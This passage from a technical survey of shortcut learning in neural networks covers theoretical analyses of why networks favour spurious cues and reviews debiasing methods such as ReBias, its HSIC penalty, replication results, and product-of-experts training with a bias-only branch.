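Every example pushes the network towards the signal, because the signal always matches the label. The 980 aligned examples also push it towards the cue, while the 20 conflicting ones push it away. As the network grows more confident in the cue, the aligned examples contribute less, even though they are just as useful for learning the signal as the conflicting ones. At a margin of 3.89, the two groups balance and the network's reliance on the cue stops growing. The push towards the signal is then only 8% of its initial strength.

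Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024) had already derived this factor in *Complexity Matters*. Once a network has made the best possible use of the cue, the gradient for the signal is $4\lambda(1-\lambda)$ times what it would be without a cue. The factor is 0.36 if a tenth of the examples conflict with the cue and 0.004 if one in a thousand does.

The XOR network has a second obstacle. When a neuron's cue weight is much larger than its other weights, $x_3$ almost always determines whether the neuron switches on, so the neuron gets almost no usable information about the first two values. LaBonte and Muthukumar show that both effects become exponentially stronger as the cue weight grows.

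### The theorem and its condition

Their main theorem describes the network after a number of steps proportional to about $\log(d)/\eta$. For a large enough constant $C$, with probability at least $1-d^{-C}$,

$$\text{Acc}_{\text{aligned}}\ge 1-d^{-C},\qquad \text{Acc}_{\text{conflicting}}\le d^{-C}.$$

As $d$ grows, accuracy approaches 100% on aligned examples and 0% on conflicting ones. The network ends up like the background-only model for frogs and birds. Margalit Glasgow had earlier proved that the same kind of network learns XOR from roughly this many examples when there is no cue.

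The theorem requires small initial weights, large batches and a sufficiently wide network. Its most restrictive condition is that $\lambda$, the share of conflicting examples, must shrink faster than $1/\log d$ as $d$ grows. The proof requires the cue weight to keep growing until the margin reaches about $\log\log d$. At that point, the gradient on an aligned example has fallen to about $1/\log d$. If $\lambda$ were larger than that, the conflicting examples would outweigh the aligned ones and the cue weight would start to shrink.

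The theorem gives no threshold to apply in practice, because in real datasets the share of conflicting examples doesn't fall as the images gain pixels. For $d=100$, $1/\log d$ is about 0.22, and in a simulation with $d=100$ and $\lambda=0.1$ the signal stayed suppressed for the whole run. The theorem also covers only a fixed length of training, so the signal might still emerge later.

### When a fixed share of examples conflicts

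The evidence for a constant $\lambda$ is preliminary. LaBonte and Muthukumar ran simulations with ten neurons and analysed a simplified model of a single neuron. In the simulations with a large enough $\lambda$, the cue weight rose exponentially, overshot the balance point and then fell, as the last row of the table would suggest. The suppression weakened, and around step 500 several neurons learned the signal. The neurons split into two sets, one for the signal and one for the cue, and the network never fully lost the cue.

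The single-neuron model gives an estimate of how long this takes. If the cue has reached its balance point $m^*=\log\frac{1-\lambda}{\lambda}$ and the signal weight starts at a small value $s_0$, the signal overtakes the cue after about

$$t=\frac{\log\left(\sqrt{m^*}/s_0\right)}{2\eta\,\lambda(1-\lambda)\,m^*}$$

steps. With $s_0=0.01$ and a learning rate of 0.05, this comes to about 250 steps if 10% of the examples conflict with the cue, 690 steps for 2%, and 8,100 steps for 0.1%. The numbers apply only to the simplified model, but they show why a network can look hopelessly biased at one stopping point and much less so at a later one.

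Earlier experiments by Qiu and colleagues had similar results. They used longer products of bits, for example 4 bits for the cue and 10 for the signal. With unlimited fresh examples, the network eventually learned the signal perfectly, even when the cue agreed with the label 99% of the time. With a limited dataset, the more slowly the network learned the signal, the worse its final performance. The networks also developed separate neurons for the cue and the signal. A probe could still read the cue after the network had learned the signal, except when the link between cue and label was weak (around 60% agreement), in which case the cue faded over time.

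If this holds more generally, it supports retraining only the last layer, as *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022) proposes. That remedy depends on the encoder having learned the signal.

A network does not always learn the easy cue first. When Qiu and colleagues used functions that a network can learn one bit at a time, it learned the cue and the signal together. This is a problem for methods that stop training early and treat the network's mistakes as the examples where the cue conflicts with the label. In these experiments, the examples those methods selected overlapped poorly with the real conflicting group.

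Longer training also does not reliably reduce simplicity bias. In *Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data*, Tsoy and Konstantinov (2024) proved that the bias grows stronger in the later stages of training on certain XOR-like data. They suggest that features from the middle of training may transfer best to new domains, and their image experiments support this.

### Wide networks and real photographs

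Other theories drop the XOR problem and simplify the network instead. As a network becomes infinitely wide, a fixed measure of similarity between examples, the *neural tangent kernel*, describes its whole training. The problem then splits into independent components, each learned at its own speed. The error on component $i$ shrinks as $e^{-\eta\kappa_i t}$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate, $t$ is training time and $\kappa_i$ is the component's eigenvalue. If the cue's eigenvalue is ten times the signal's, 63% of the signal's error remains when the cue's error has fallen to 1%.

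Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, worked out these components for a network without ReLUs on clustered data, such as frogs in swamps and frogs against the sky. Larger clusters produce larger eigenvalues, so the network first learns what most examples have in common. In the small image networks they examined, the leading components responded to the background in Waterbirds and to the edges of the face or the background, rather than the hair, in CelebA.

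The imbalance can outlast training. If the cluster centres are at right angles to each other, the final weight on the direction of cluster $k$ has size

$$\frac{\pi_k\lVert\mu_k\rVert}{\sigma^2+\pi_k\lVert\mu_k\rVert^2},$$

where $\pi_k$ is the cluster's share of the data, $\lVert\mu_k\rVert$ the distance of its centre from zero, and $\sigma^2$ the average spread within clusters. Take centres at distance 1, one cluster with 49% of the data and another with 1%. With a spread of 1, the weights are 0.33 and 0.01, so the large cluster counts 33 times as much. With a spread of 0.001, they are 0.998 and 0.909, and cluster size hardly matters. The variety within each group therefore matters as well as the number of examples.

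This result seems to contradict Hermann and colleagues, who proved that networks with ReLUs are biased towards the more available property but networks without them are not. But Hermann and colleagues varied how large a property's numbers were and assumed that the data had very little spread. Lim and colleagues varied how many examples shared the property, and found an effect on the trained network only when the spread was substantial. It seems that both kinds of advantage exist, and that a typical background has both.

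Lim and colleagues also tested an older explanation, that shortcuts arise because training keeps increasing the margins on examples the network already gets right. They penalised large margins, but large clusters still dominated, so margin growth cannot be the only cause.

Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, derived a condition under which a wide network learns the cue first:

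$$\beta_{\text{cue}}\,(2\alpha-1)>\beta_{\text{signal}}$$

$\alpha$ is the share of aligned examples and each $\beta$ is the strength of a property in the input. The cue needs to be only 1.11 times as strong as the signal if 95% of the examples are aligned, but five times as strong if 60% are. The strengths are unknown for real images, so the condition cannot predict what will happen on a given dataset. In the same paper, Fazla and Hashemi trained a ResNet-50 on Waterbirds and tested it every few epochs on the bird and the background separately. For landbirds on land, the network's output for the background alone settled much faster than its output for the bird alone.

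### Cues take up fewer dimensions

A different account looks at the shape of the features instead of the speed of learning. Park, Jung and colleagues, in *Self-supervised debiasing using low rank regularization*, stacked the features of many examples into a matrix and measured its *effective rank*, roughly the number of independent directions along which the features vary. If $\bar\sigma_i$ are the matrix's singular values (its extent along each direction), scaled to add up to 1, then

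$$\rho=-\sum_i\bar\sigma_i\log\bar\sigma_i.$$

Four equal directions give $\rho=1.39$. If one direction has 97% of the total and the other three 1% each, $\rho$ is only 0.17.

Park and colleagues trained networks on coloured digits and found that the effective rank of the features fell as the link between colour and digit grew stronger. The features might have varied less simply because a dataset in which every 3 is green contains less variety. To test whether low rank itself causes shortcuts, the team added a penalty that forced the features to be redundant. Accuracy dropped sharply on conflicting examples but held up fairly well on aligned ones. A network limited to a few feature directions therefore seems to use them to represent the cue.

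Vadakkeeveetil Sreelatha, Kappiyath and colleagues (2024), in *DeNetDM*, connected this to depth. They proved that cue-aligned examples have a lower rank than cue-conflicting ones if the signal is distributed the same way in both. They also proved that the chance of a property of rank $r$ surviving to layer $L$ has an upper bound proportional to $r^{-L}$. The bound for a rank-2 property is 8 times the bound for a rank-4 property at layer 3, and 32 times at layer 5. Deeper networks should therefore be more likely to keep only the low-rank property.

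Their experiments on coloured digits fit this prediction. In untrained networks with three to five layers, both colour and digit became harder to read with probes as depth increased, and the decline was steeper for the digit. Early in training, colour quickly became easier to read in both the three-layer and five-layer networks, while the digit became easier to read in the three-layer network than in the five-layer one. This also agrees with Hermann and colleagues' finding that depth strengthens the preference for available cues.

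The second theorem assumes that all the properties are equally informative about the label. A cue that is right 98% of the time is less informative than the signal, so the theorem does not cover the typical shortcut. The researchers also assumed, rather than measured, that a digit's shape has a higher rank than its colour, reasoning that shape takes more information to store. The rank explanation is plausible for colours and backgrounds, but less well established than the gradient mechanism.

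### Repeated data, pretraining and several cues

LaBonte and Muthukumar train their network on each example only once. In practice, networks are trained on the same examples many times and can memorise the few that conflict with the cue, such as the 56 waterbirds on land. The gradients from those examples then shrink too, so training may stop pushing the network towards the signal before the network has learned it. This seems to have happened in Shah and colleagues' experiment, where training accuracy was high.

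The XOR proof also assumes small random initial weights, whereas many image encoders start from weights pretrained on ImageNet or web data. Such an encoder may already represent both the signal and the cue, so the cue's head start could be smaller, or larger if pretraining has made the network sensitive to cues such as compression. Hermann and colleagues found that changes to the background also affected ImageNet-pretrained networks on Waterbirds, so pretraining does not remove the problem, though experiments are needed to measure how much it helps.

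Finally, the XOR model has one signal and one cue, while real images contain many of each. Park and colleagues tested digits with two background colours. The left colour matched the digit in 99% of the training examples, and the right colour in 95%. After ordinary training, accuracy was 96.6% on test images where only the left colour matched the digit and 29.3% where only the right colour did. They also tested Learning from Failure (LfF), a debiasing method that gives more weight to examples that are hard for a deliberately biased network. LfF reversed the pattern, with 4.7% accuracy where only the left colour matched and 98.6% where only the right colour did. Where neither colour matched, accuracy was 7.6% after ordinary training and 5.1% with LfF.

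## ReBias: training features to be independent of a deliberately biased model

Labelling the cue in every training picture is feasible when the cue is a hospital or a person's gender, but nobody can list every texture that might appear in a photograph. ReBias, the method of Bahng and colleagues, replaces the labels with a second network whose architecture lets it use little besides the cue. During training, a penalty pushes the main network's features towards statistical independence from the biased network's features.

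### Building a network that can use only the cue

The design of the biased network depends on the cue. For the coloured digits of Biased MNIST, the main network has four layers of 7×7 filters, so it can respond to the shape of a stroke. The biased network has the same four layers with 1×1 filters. It processes each pixel separately and averages the results over the image, so it can detect colours but not how they are arranged.

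For photographs, the cue is texture. The main network is a ResNet-18, in which each final feature can depend on a region 435 pixels wide. The biased network, a BagNet-18, is limited to regions 43 pixels wide, which are large enough to show fur or water but not the outline of an animal. For videos, the main network combines frames over time, while the biased network handles each frame separately, so it can recognise a swimming pool but not a swimmer's movements.

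Bahng and colleagues state two conditions for a good set $G$ of biased networks. As before, $S$ is the signal, $B$ the cue and $X$ the input, and $\perp$ means "is independent of".

- **Recall:** for every joint distribution of $B$ and $X$, some network $g$ in $G$ satisfies $g(X)\approx p(B\mid X)$. The set must be able to detect the cue in all its forms.
- **Precision:** every $g$ in $G$ satisfies $g(X)\perp S\mid B$. Once the cue is known, the output of $g$ must contain no further information about the signal.

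Real architectures meet these conditions only roughly. A BagNet that recognises swamp water can also recognise frog skin, which is part of the signal. Even the 1×1 network for digits is not perfectly precise. Chakraborty and Das (2021, *RC2020 Report*) found in a replication that it scored exactly 10%, the level of chance, on randomly coloured digits when the training colours matched the digit at least 98% of the time. When they matched 85% of the time, it scored 15.5%, perhaps because the amount of white in a picture is a clue to the digit. Bahng and colleagues therefore use a penalty rather than a strict requirement, so that the main network can keep some useful information that the biased network also captures.

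### Measuring dependence with kernel matrices

The penalty needs a measure of dependence between two sets of features, and correlation can miss dependence. If $u$ is equally likely to be $-1$, $0$ or $1$ and $v=u^2$, then $u$ determines $v$, but their correlation is zero. ReBias uses the *Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion* (HSIC), which Gretton, Bousquet and colleagues (2005) introduced in *Measuring Statistical Dependence with Hilbert-Schmidt Norms*. With the similarity function below, the true value of HSIC is zero only if the two variables are independent.

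The calculation compares similarities between examples. For a batch of $m$ examples with features $u_1,\dots,u_m$ from the main network, the similarity of each pair is

$$K_{ij}=\exp\left(-\frac{\lVert u_i-u_j\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right),$$

which is 1 for identical features and close to 0 for distant ones. The biased network's features give a second matrix $L$ in the same way. Centring each matrix, by subtracting its row and column means and adding back its overall mean, gives $\bar K$ and $\bar L$. Then

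$$\text{HSIC}=\frac{1}{(m-1)^2}\sum_{i,j}\bar K_{ij}\,\bar L_{ij}.$$

The sum is large if the pairs that are similar in one network's features are also similar in the other's.

Take four pictures: a frog in a swamp, a frog against the sky, a bird in a swamp and a bird against the sky. Suppose the biased network separates the backgrounds so widely that pictures with the same background have similarity 1 and the others 0. If the main network separates the animals just as widely, the centred matrices are

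$$\bar K=\frac12\begin{pmatrix}1&1&-1&-1\\1&1&-1&-1\\-1&-1&1&1\\-1&-1&1&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad \bar L=\frac12\begin{pmatrix}1&-1&1&-1\\-1&1&-1&1\\1&-1&1&-1\\-1&1&-1&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

Eight of the sixteen products are $+\frac14$ and eight are $-\frac14$, so HSIC is 0. If the main network also separates the pictures by background, $\bar K$ equals $\bar L$, every product is $+\frac14$, and HSIC is $4/9\approx0.44$.

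The result depends on the *bandwidth* $\sigma$, whose importance Schrab (2025) stresses in *A Practical Introduction to Kernel Discrepancies*. If $\sigma$ is much larger than the distances between features, all similarities are close to 1 and HSIC is close to 0, even for strongly dependent features. Bahng and colleagues set $\sigma$ to 1 for the digits and to the median distance between features for photographs and videos.

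ReBias also uses a corrected estimator that leaves out each example's similarity to itself and is right on average over many batches. Its value on a single small batch can still be far off. On the four pictures, it gives $-0.33$ if the main network separates the animals and $0.67$ if it separates the backgrounds, while the true values in a large collection with all four combinations equally common would be 0 and 0.25.

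### Training the two networks together

With $f$ for the main network, $g$ for the biased one and $\mathcal L$ for the classification loss, the objective is

$$\min_f\Big\{\mathcal L(f)+\lambda\max_{g}\big(\text{HSIC}(f,g)-\lambda_g\mathcal L(g)\big)\Big\}.$$

Each batch brings two updates, with both weights $\lambda$ and $\lambda_g$ set to 1 in all the experiments:

1. Change $f$ to lower $\mathcal L(f)+\lambda\,\text{HSIC}(f,g)$, keeping $g$ fixed.
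2. Change $g$ to lower $\mathcal L(g)-\lambda_g\,\text{HSIC}(f,g)$, keeping $f$ fixed.

The biased network learns to classify from the cue and to resemble the main network as closely as its architecture allows. Because $g$ changes along with $f$, any encoding of colour that a 1×1 network can reproduce soon raises the penalty. If $g$ stayed fixed, $f$ could lower the penalty by encoding colour differently.

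Moving $f$ outside the set of functions that the restricted architecture can compute would not be enough to debias it, because a network that combines colour with shape is also outside that set. The penalty therefore has to do more than make the two networks differ. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2023), a textbook co-written by one of the inventors of ReBias, nevertheless describes training as successful when $f$ leaves the set.

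A small test shows that ReBias can work even when no training examples conflict with the cue. Bahng and colleagues generated points with one coordinate for the cue and one for the signal, and the two agreed perfectly in training. An ordinary small network scored 55% on test data in which the coordinates were no longer linked. Training it with ReBias, using biased networks that received only the cue coordinate, raised the score to 89%.

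### What independence means for two networks

For linear networks, independence has an exact geometric meaning. Let $f(x)=Ax+a$ and $g(x)=Cx+c$, and let the inputs follow a normal distribution with covariance matrix $\Sigma$. Both outputs are then jointly normal, and jointly normal variables are independent exactly when their covariance is zero. The covariance is

$$\text{Cov}(f(X),g(X))=A\Sigma C^{\top},$$

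so the networks are independent if and only if $A\Sigma C^{\top}=0$. With one output each, this means that their weight vectors are at right angles, as measured by $\Sigma$.

Whether the main network has to ignore the cue or subtract it depends on $\Sigma$. Suppose the input consists only of a signal $s$ and a cue $b$, each with variance 1, and their correlation is $r$. The biased network outputs $b$. A main network $w_1s+w_2b$ then has covariance $rw_1+w_2$ with the biased network, which is zero if $w_2=-rw_1$. The main network therefore ignores the cue if $r=0$, but otherwise has to subtract $rw_1b$ from $w_1s$.

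In the running example of 1,000 frogs and birds, where the background matches the label 98% of the time, $r=0.96$ and the network outputs $s-0.96\,b$. With $+1$ for frogs and swamps and $-1$ for birds and sky, a frog against the sky scores 1.96 and a frog in a swamp only 0.04. Both are on the right side of zero, but a little noise would be enough to misclassify most of the frogs. (These values are not normally distributed, so the output is only uncorrelated with the background, not independent of it.)

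Bahng and colleagues have no complete theory for non-linear networks, but they describe how the penalty acts on a pair of examples. It pushes two pictures' features apart in the main network if the biased network places them closer together than average, and pulls them together if the biased network places them further apart than average. Two swamp pictures therefore move apart, and a swamp picture and a sky picture move together. This helps when the two swamp pictures show a frog and a bird. Usually, though, both show frogs, and the penalty works against the classification loss, which pulls their features together.

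### Independence conflicts with accuracy

If the biased network predicts the label well, an accurate main network cannot be independent of it. Independent features would make the main network's predictions independent of the background too. Since half the pictures show swamps, such predictions would match the background exactly half the time. The background is wrong about the label in only 2% of the pictures, so the predictions could be right in at most

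$$50\%+2\%=52\%$$

of them. A perfect frog classifier agrees with the background 98% of the time, and full independence rules it out.

For ten digits whose colours match 99% of the time, an independent network can, by the same argument, score at most about 11% on data like the training data. ReBias scored 100% on such data, so its features must have remained strongly dependent on those of the biased network, whatever the measured HSIC. Bahng and colleagues found that unbiased accuracy rose from about 33% to over 60% as HSIC fell during training. Reducing the measured dependence therefore seems to help, but the method does not reach the independence that motivates it.

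The penalty also barely distinguishes the signal from the shortcut when the shortcut is a strong cue, which is when debiasing matters most. With similarities of 0 and 1, as in the four-picture example, the large-sample HSIC between a perfect animal classifier and the background network is $r^2/4$. That is 0.23 for the frog data, compared with 0.25 for a main network that copies the background. If the background matched the label only 60% of the time, $r$ would be 0.2 and the two values would be 0.01 and 0.25, so the animal classifier would be penalised much less than the copy.

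The penalty can still help when the cue is strong, since real features can take many values and the penalty may slow how quickly the network learns the cue early in training. But the weight $\lambda$ then sets a compromise between fitting the labels and staying independent of the biased network, and that compromise may not favour the signal.

### Independence within each label

The conflict disappears if the features only have to be independent among examples with the same label:

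$$f(X)\perp g(X)\mid Y.$$

Bahng and colleagues mention this condition as one that fairness researchers use when the cue is labelled, but ReBias itself does not use it. A corresponding penalty would calculate HSIC separately for each label and average the results:

$$\sum_y p(y)\,\text{HSIC}(f,g\mid Y=y).$$

A perfect classifier whose features are the same for all frogs satisfies the condition automatically, because a constant is independent of everything. A main network that copies the background does not, because its features differ between frogs in swamps and frogs against the sky. In the frog data, the two penalties come to:

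| Main network | HSIC over all pictures | HSIC within labels |
|---|---|---|
| Separates animals | 0.23 | 0 |
| Separates backgrounds | 0.25 | 0.0015 |

The within-label version favors the signal without punishing accuracy. However, its penalty for the shortcut is very small, because only 2% of the frogs provide evidence against it. With 256 digits per batch and a correlation of 0.999, about three quarters of batches contain no cue-conflicting image at all. A within-label penalty would need a large weight or extra copies of the conflicting examples, and if the training data contains none, it cannot penalize the shortcut.

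Hong and Yang, in *Unbiased Classification Through Bias-Contrastive and Bias-Balanced Learning* (2021), keep the deliberately biased network but compare examples within labels. They train it beforehand and measure how far apart it places two images. Their loss, SoftCon, pulls together the main network's features for images with the same label, giving more weight to pairs that the biased network places far apart. For image $i$, it is

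$$-\sum_{j:\,y_j=y_i}\frac{d_{ij}}{\sum_{k:\,y_k=y_i}d_{ik}}\,\log\frac{e^{z_i\cdot z_j/\tau}}{\sum_{a\neq i}e^{z_i\cdot z_a/\tau}}.$$

Here $z_i$ is the main network's feature vector scaled to length 1, $\tau$ is a constant, and $d_{ij}$ is one minus the cosine of the angle between the biased network's features for images $i$ and $j$. A pair of frogs in swamps has a distance near zero and hardly counts, while a frog in a swamp paired with a frog against the sky counts heavily. Hong and Yang also sample images more often when their cue is unusual for their label, which addresses the shortage of conflicting examples.

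### Coloured digits and the replication

The main evidence for ReBias comes from Biased MNIST. Bahng and colleagues compared ReBias with ordinary training and with RUBi and LearnedMixin, two methods that use the biased network's predictions to modify the main network's during training. Chakraborty and Das reran most of the comparison with the original code. *Context-Enriched Contrastive Loss* (2025) quotes a third set of results, from Hong and Yang. The table shows percentage accuracy on randomly coloured test digits, grouped by how often the colour matched the digit in training.

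| Results | Method | 0.999 | 0.997 | 0.995 | 0.990 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Ordinary training | 10.4 | 33.4 | 72.1 | 89.1 |
| Original | LearnedMixin | 12.1 | 50.2 | 78.2 | 88.3 |
| Original | RUBi | 13.7 | 43.0 | 90.4 | 93.6 |
| Original | ReBias | 22.7 | 64.2 | 76.0 | 88.1 |
| Replication | Ordinary training | 10.2 | 48.6 | 73.0 | 88.1 |
| Replication | RUBi | 10.4 | 35.5 | 65.8 | 84.4 |
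| Replication | ReBias | 21.1 | 62.0 | 75.8 | 87.6 |
| Third set | Ordinary training | 11.8 | 57.2 | 74.5 | 88.9 |
| Third set | RUBi | 10.6 | 49.6 | 71.8 | 85.9 |
| Third set | ReBias | 26.5 | 65.8 | 75.4 | 88.4 |

ReBias scores are similar in all three sets, but the gain over ordinary training varies. At a correlation of 0.997, it was 31 points in the original, 13 in the replication and 9 in the third set. The original figure for ordinary training, 33.4%, is the average of three runs with a standard error of 12.1 points, so the largest improvement in the original paper is measured against a very unstable baseline.

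The gain at a correlation of 0.999 is more consistent, at 11 to 15 points, although the resulting accuracy is still poor. At 0.990, ReBias did slightly worse than ordinary training in all three sets. Chakraborty and Das also tested correlations of 0.98, 0.95, 0.90 and 0.85. At each of these, ordinary training reached at least 93.6% accuracy and was ahead of ReBias by 0.1 to 0.3 points, which is practically a tie.

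In the original experiments, RUBi clearly beat ReBias at the 0.995 and 0.990 settings, but it scored lower than ordinary training at both settings in the other two sets of experiments. Chakraborty and Das write that they reproduced the digit results to within 1%. That is true of some ReBias scores, but their RUBi score at 0.995 is almost 25 points lower than the original.

Unbiased accuracy also hides a failure of LearnedMixin. On test digits coloured as in training, it scored between 2.9% and 33.6%, while ReBias scored 100%. LearnedMixin had apparently learned to avoid the answer that the colour suggests, even when that answer was right. ReBias improved accuracy on unusual pairings of colour and digit without losing accuracy on the usual ones.

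Training details can matter as much as the module. Bahng and colleagues report that replacing the optimiser Adam, a variant of gradient descent, with the newer AdamP raised ReBias's accuracy from 74.9% to 80.9% at a correlation of 0.995. This increase is larger than ReBias's gain over ordinary training at the same correlation in any of the three sets of results.

### Photographs and videos

Natural photographs have no texture labels, so Bahng and colleagues sorted images from nine broad ImageNet classes into nine clusters by texture, based on an early layer of another network. They averaged the accuracies for all combinations of class and texture with more than ten images, giving rare and common combinations equal weight. They also tested on ImageNet-A, which contains photos that an ImageNet-trained network misclassifies, and ImageNet-C, which adds noise, blur and other corruptions.

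| Method | Ordinary test | Texture-balanced | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 90.8 | 88.8 | 24.9 | 54.2 |
| RUBi | 90.5 | 88.6 | 27.7 | 53.7 |
| LearnedMixin | 64.1 | 62.7 | 15.0 | 27.5 |
| Training on restyled images | 88.4 | 86.6 | 24.6 | 61.1 |
| ReBias | 91.9 | 90.5 | 29.6 | 57.5 |

ReBias did best on three of the four tests, but its 1.7-point improvement on the texture-balanced test is no larger than the standard error of its score. It is also unclear how much of the improvement comes from relying less on texture. In four of the nine classes, a single texture cluster contains more than 30% of the images. Ordinary training scored 90.6% on those classes and 86.3% on the rest, while ReBias scored 94.8% and 90.4%. Both groups improved by about four points and the gap between them stayed almost the same, so the network seems to have improved in general,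 although Bahng and colleagues present these scores as evidence that ReBias overcomes the bias.

Chakraborty and Das could not confirm the ImageNet results. Their graphics card had too little memory for batches of 128 images, so they used batches of 16, and the gradients of ReBias grew out of control after the first pass through the data. Other optimisers, learning rates and bandwidths did not help, nor did adding up the gradients of eight small batches before each update. Bahng and colleagues replied that HSIC needs large batches and that adding up gradients does not solve the problem.

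The reply is plausible, because HSIC compares pairs of images within a batch. A batch of 128 contains 8,128 pairs, while eight batches of 16 contain only 960. But something else in the data or evaluation probably differed too, because in the replication the BagNet trained alone scored 0% on the texture-balanced test, and ordinary training scored 5.9% on ImageNet-A, far below the original 24.9%. The failed replication shows that ReBias can be hard to train, but it leaves open whether the original ImageNet gains were real.

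Bahng and colleagues trained on ten kinds of action from Kinetics, a large video collection in which the setting often reveals the action. They tested on Mimetics, in which mime artists perform the same actions without the usual surroundings or objects. Accuracy on Mimetics rose from 18.9% with ordinary training to 22.4% with ReBias, and accuracy on Kinetics rose from 54.5% to 55.8%. RUBi and LearnedMixin did much worse than ordinary training on both datasets.

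The 3.5-point gain on Mimetics corresponds to only about five videos, because the full dataset has 713 videos in 50 classes and ten classes contain roughly 140. Guessing among ten classes would score around 10%, so even the debiased network recognised few of the mimed actions.

### Later comparisons and uses

Whether ReBias helps depends heavily on how well the biased architecture fits the cue. *Learning Debiased Representation via Disentangled Feature Augmentation* (2021) compared ReBias with ordinary training and with Learning from Failure (LfF), whose biased network has an ordinary architecture. The datasets were coloured digits, small photos in which each class usually has its own corruption (such as frost), and faces to be classified by age, in which most women are young and most men are old.

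| Dataset | Conflicting examples | Ordinary training | LfF | ReBias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured digits | 0.5% | 35.2 | 52.5 | 70.5 |
| Coloured digits | 5% | 82.2 | 80.6 | 97.0 |
| Corrupted photos | 0.5% | 23.1 | 28.6 | 22.3 |
| Corrupted photos | 5% | 39.4 | 50.3 | 43.4 |
| Faces | 0.5% | 56.9 | 62.2 | 59.5 |

ReBias was the best method on the digits, where a network with a small field of view captures the colour almost perfectly. It was well behind LfF on the corrupted photos and slightly behind on the faces, where gender is not a matter of local texture. On the digits, ReBias gained 15 points with 5% conflicting examples, a level at which Chakraborty and Das found no benefit in their replication. Ordinary training reached only 82% in this comparison, which used a different network and a different version of the digits, so there was much more room for improvement.

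Newer methods have outperformed ReBias on Biased MNIST. *Invariant Representations with Stochastically Quantized Neural Networks* (2022) reports 90.6% at a correlation of 0.995, compared with the 76.0% originally published for ReBias. In *Context-Enriched Contrastive Loss*, SoftCon reached 65.6% at 0.999 and 87.2% at 0.997, and the paper's own method reached 74.0% and 93.1%. That paper's training pipeline also changes image colours at random, which by itself weakens a colour cue, so the loss functions may not account for all of the improvement. Still, SoftCon's success suggests that a deliberately biased network can be more useful for choosing which same-label images to pull together than as a model to be independent of.

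The HSIC penalty is also used outside image classification. *Improving Recommendation Fairness via Graph Structure and Representation Augmentation* (2025) trains one representation of users that encodes sensitive information and, much as ReBias does, penalises the dependence of a second representation on the first. *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (2025) applies the penalty to reward models, which score language models' answers, to keep part of the representation independent of a stand-in for the spurious cue. The penalty helped when training data were limited.

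*BiasFlow* (2026), a recent method for images, aligns features conditionally instead of seeking full independence. During training, it penalises the distance between the average features of different groups. On CelebA, *BiasFlow* froze the features and trained a new classifier on the original, skewed data. Worst-group accuracy was 64.1% with the penalty and 40.7% without it. Both results used a training method that gives more weight to groups with high loss. A probe could still read gender from the features with 72.2% accuracy, down from 92.5%, because matching two groups' averages leaves other differences that a probe can use.

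## Training beside a bias-only branch and discarding it at test time

ReBias trains a network to be independent of a biased one. Other methods combine the predictions of a biased network and the main network during training. The biased branch already supplies the shortcut cue, so the main network gains little by learning it too. At test time, developers discard the branch and use the main network alone.

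Researchers developed most of these methods for language tasks, where withholding part of the input is often enough to restrict a branch to the cue. In visual question answering, for example, a model receives a picture and a question about it, but it can often guess "yellow" from the words "what colour is the banana". A branch that receives only the question can use only such regularities.

### Multiplying two predictions

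The basic version is the *product of experts*, which Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2019), in *Don't Take the Easy Way Out*, adapted from an older method for combining models. They train the branch first and then freeze it. For each label $k$, the main network gives a probability $p_k$ and the branch a probability $b_k$. Training adds the logarithms of the two and normalises the result, which amounts to multiplying the probabilities and rescaling them to add up to 1:

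$$\hat p_k=\frac{p_k\,b_k}{\sum_j p_j\,b_j}$$

The loss is $-\log\hat p_y$ for the correct label $y$, so it judges only the combination.

The justification comes from Bayes' rule. If the signal $S$ and the cue $B$ are independent among examples with the same label, then

$$p(Y\mid S,B)\;\propto\;p(Y\mid S)\,p(B\mid Y)\;\propto\;\frac{p(Y\mid S)\,p(Y\mid B)}{p(Y)}.$$

If the labels are equally common, $p(Y)$ drops out. If the branch outputs $p(Y\mid B)$, the product fits the data best when the main network outputs $p(Y\mid S)$, the prediction from the signal alone. The independence condition is plausible for birds pasted onto random backgrounds, but less so for photos of real frogs, which are more likely to be half under water in a swamp.

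The gradient shows what happens during training. Let $z_k$ be the main network's scores, so that $p_k$ is proportional to $e^{z_k}$. The loss is then

$$\ell=-z_y-\log b_y+\log\sum_j e^{z_j}b_j,\qquad \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial z_k}=\hat p_k-\mathbb 1[k=y],$$

where the last term is 1 for the correct label and 0 otherwise. Ordinary training has the same gradient with $p_k$ in place of $\hat p_k$. An example therefore pulls on the score of its correct label with strength $1-\hat p_y$, which is small whenever the branch already gets the example right.

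Take 100 pictures of swamps, 98 with frogs and 2 with birds. The branch gives "frog" a probability of 0.98, and the main network is still undecided at 0.5, so the combination also says 0.98. Each frog pulls towards its label with a strength of $1-0.98=0.02$, and each bird with 0.98:

$$98\times0.02=1.96,\qquad 2\times0.98=1.96.$$

The frog pictures push the main network towards the rule "swamp means frog" and the bird pictures push it away equally, so the two effects cancel. Without the branch, each picture would contribute 0.5, for a total of 49 from the frogs and 1 from the birds, and the net push towards the rule would be $49-1=48$.

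The branch also weakens the pull towards the signal. All 100 pictures pull towards it, but their combined strength is 3.92, compared with 50 without the branch. That is 8%, the same fraction that remained in the XOR analysis once an ordinary network had made full use of a cue with 2% conflicting examples. The advantage is that developers can remove the part that now holds the cue, and large cue weights do not block the main network's neurons. Clark and colleagues acknowledge that the method effectively reduces the amount of training data. If the cue were right every time, a calibrated branch would be certain of every answer, all the pulls would be zero and the main network would learn nothing.

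### A branch that is too sure or not sure enough

The pulls cancel only if the branch is *calibrated*, meaning that when it gives a probability of 0.98, it is right 98% of the time. The next table repeats the calculation for other values. Its last column gives the probability of "frog" that a main network would eventually assign to a swamp picture if it could use only the background.

| Branch's probability for "frog" | Pull of 98 frogs | Pull of 2 birds | Net pull towards the cue | Main network ends at |
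|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 (no help) | 49 | 1 | 48 | 98% |
| 0.90 | 9.8 | 1.8 | 8.0 | 84% |
| 0.98 | 1.96 | 1.96 | 0 | 50% |
| 0.999 | 0.10 | 2.00 | −1.9 | 5% |

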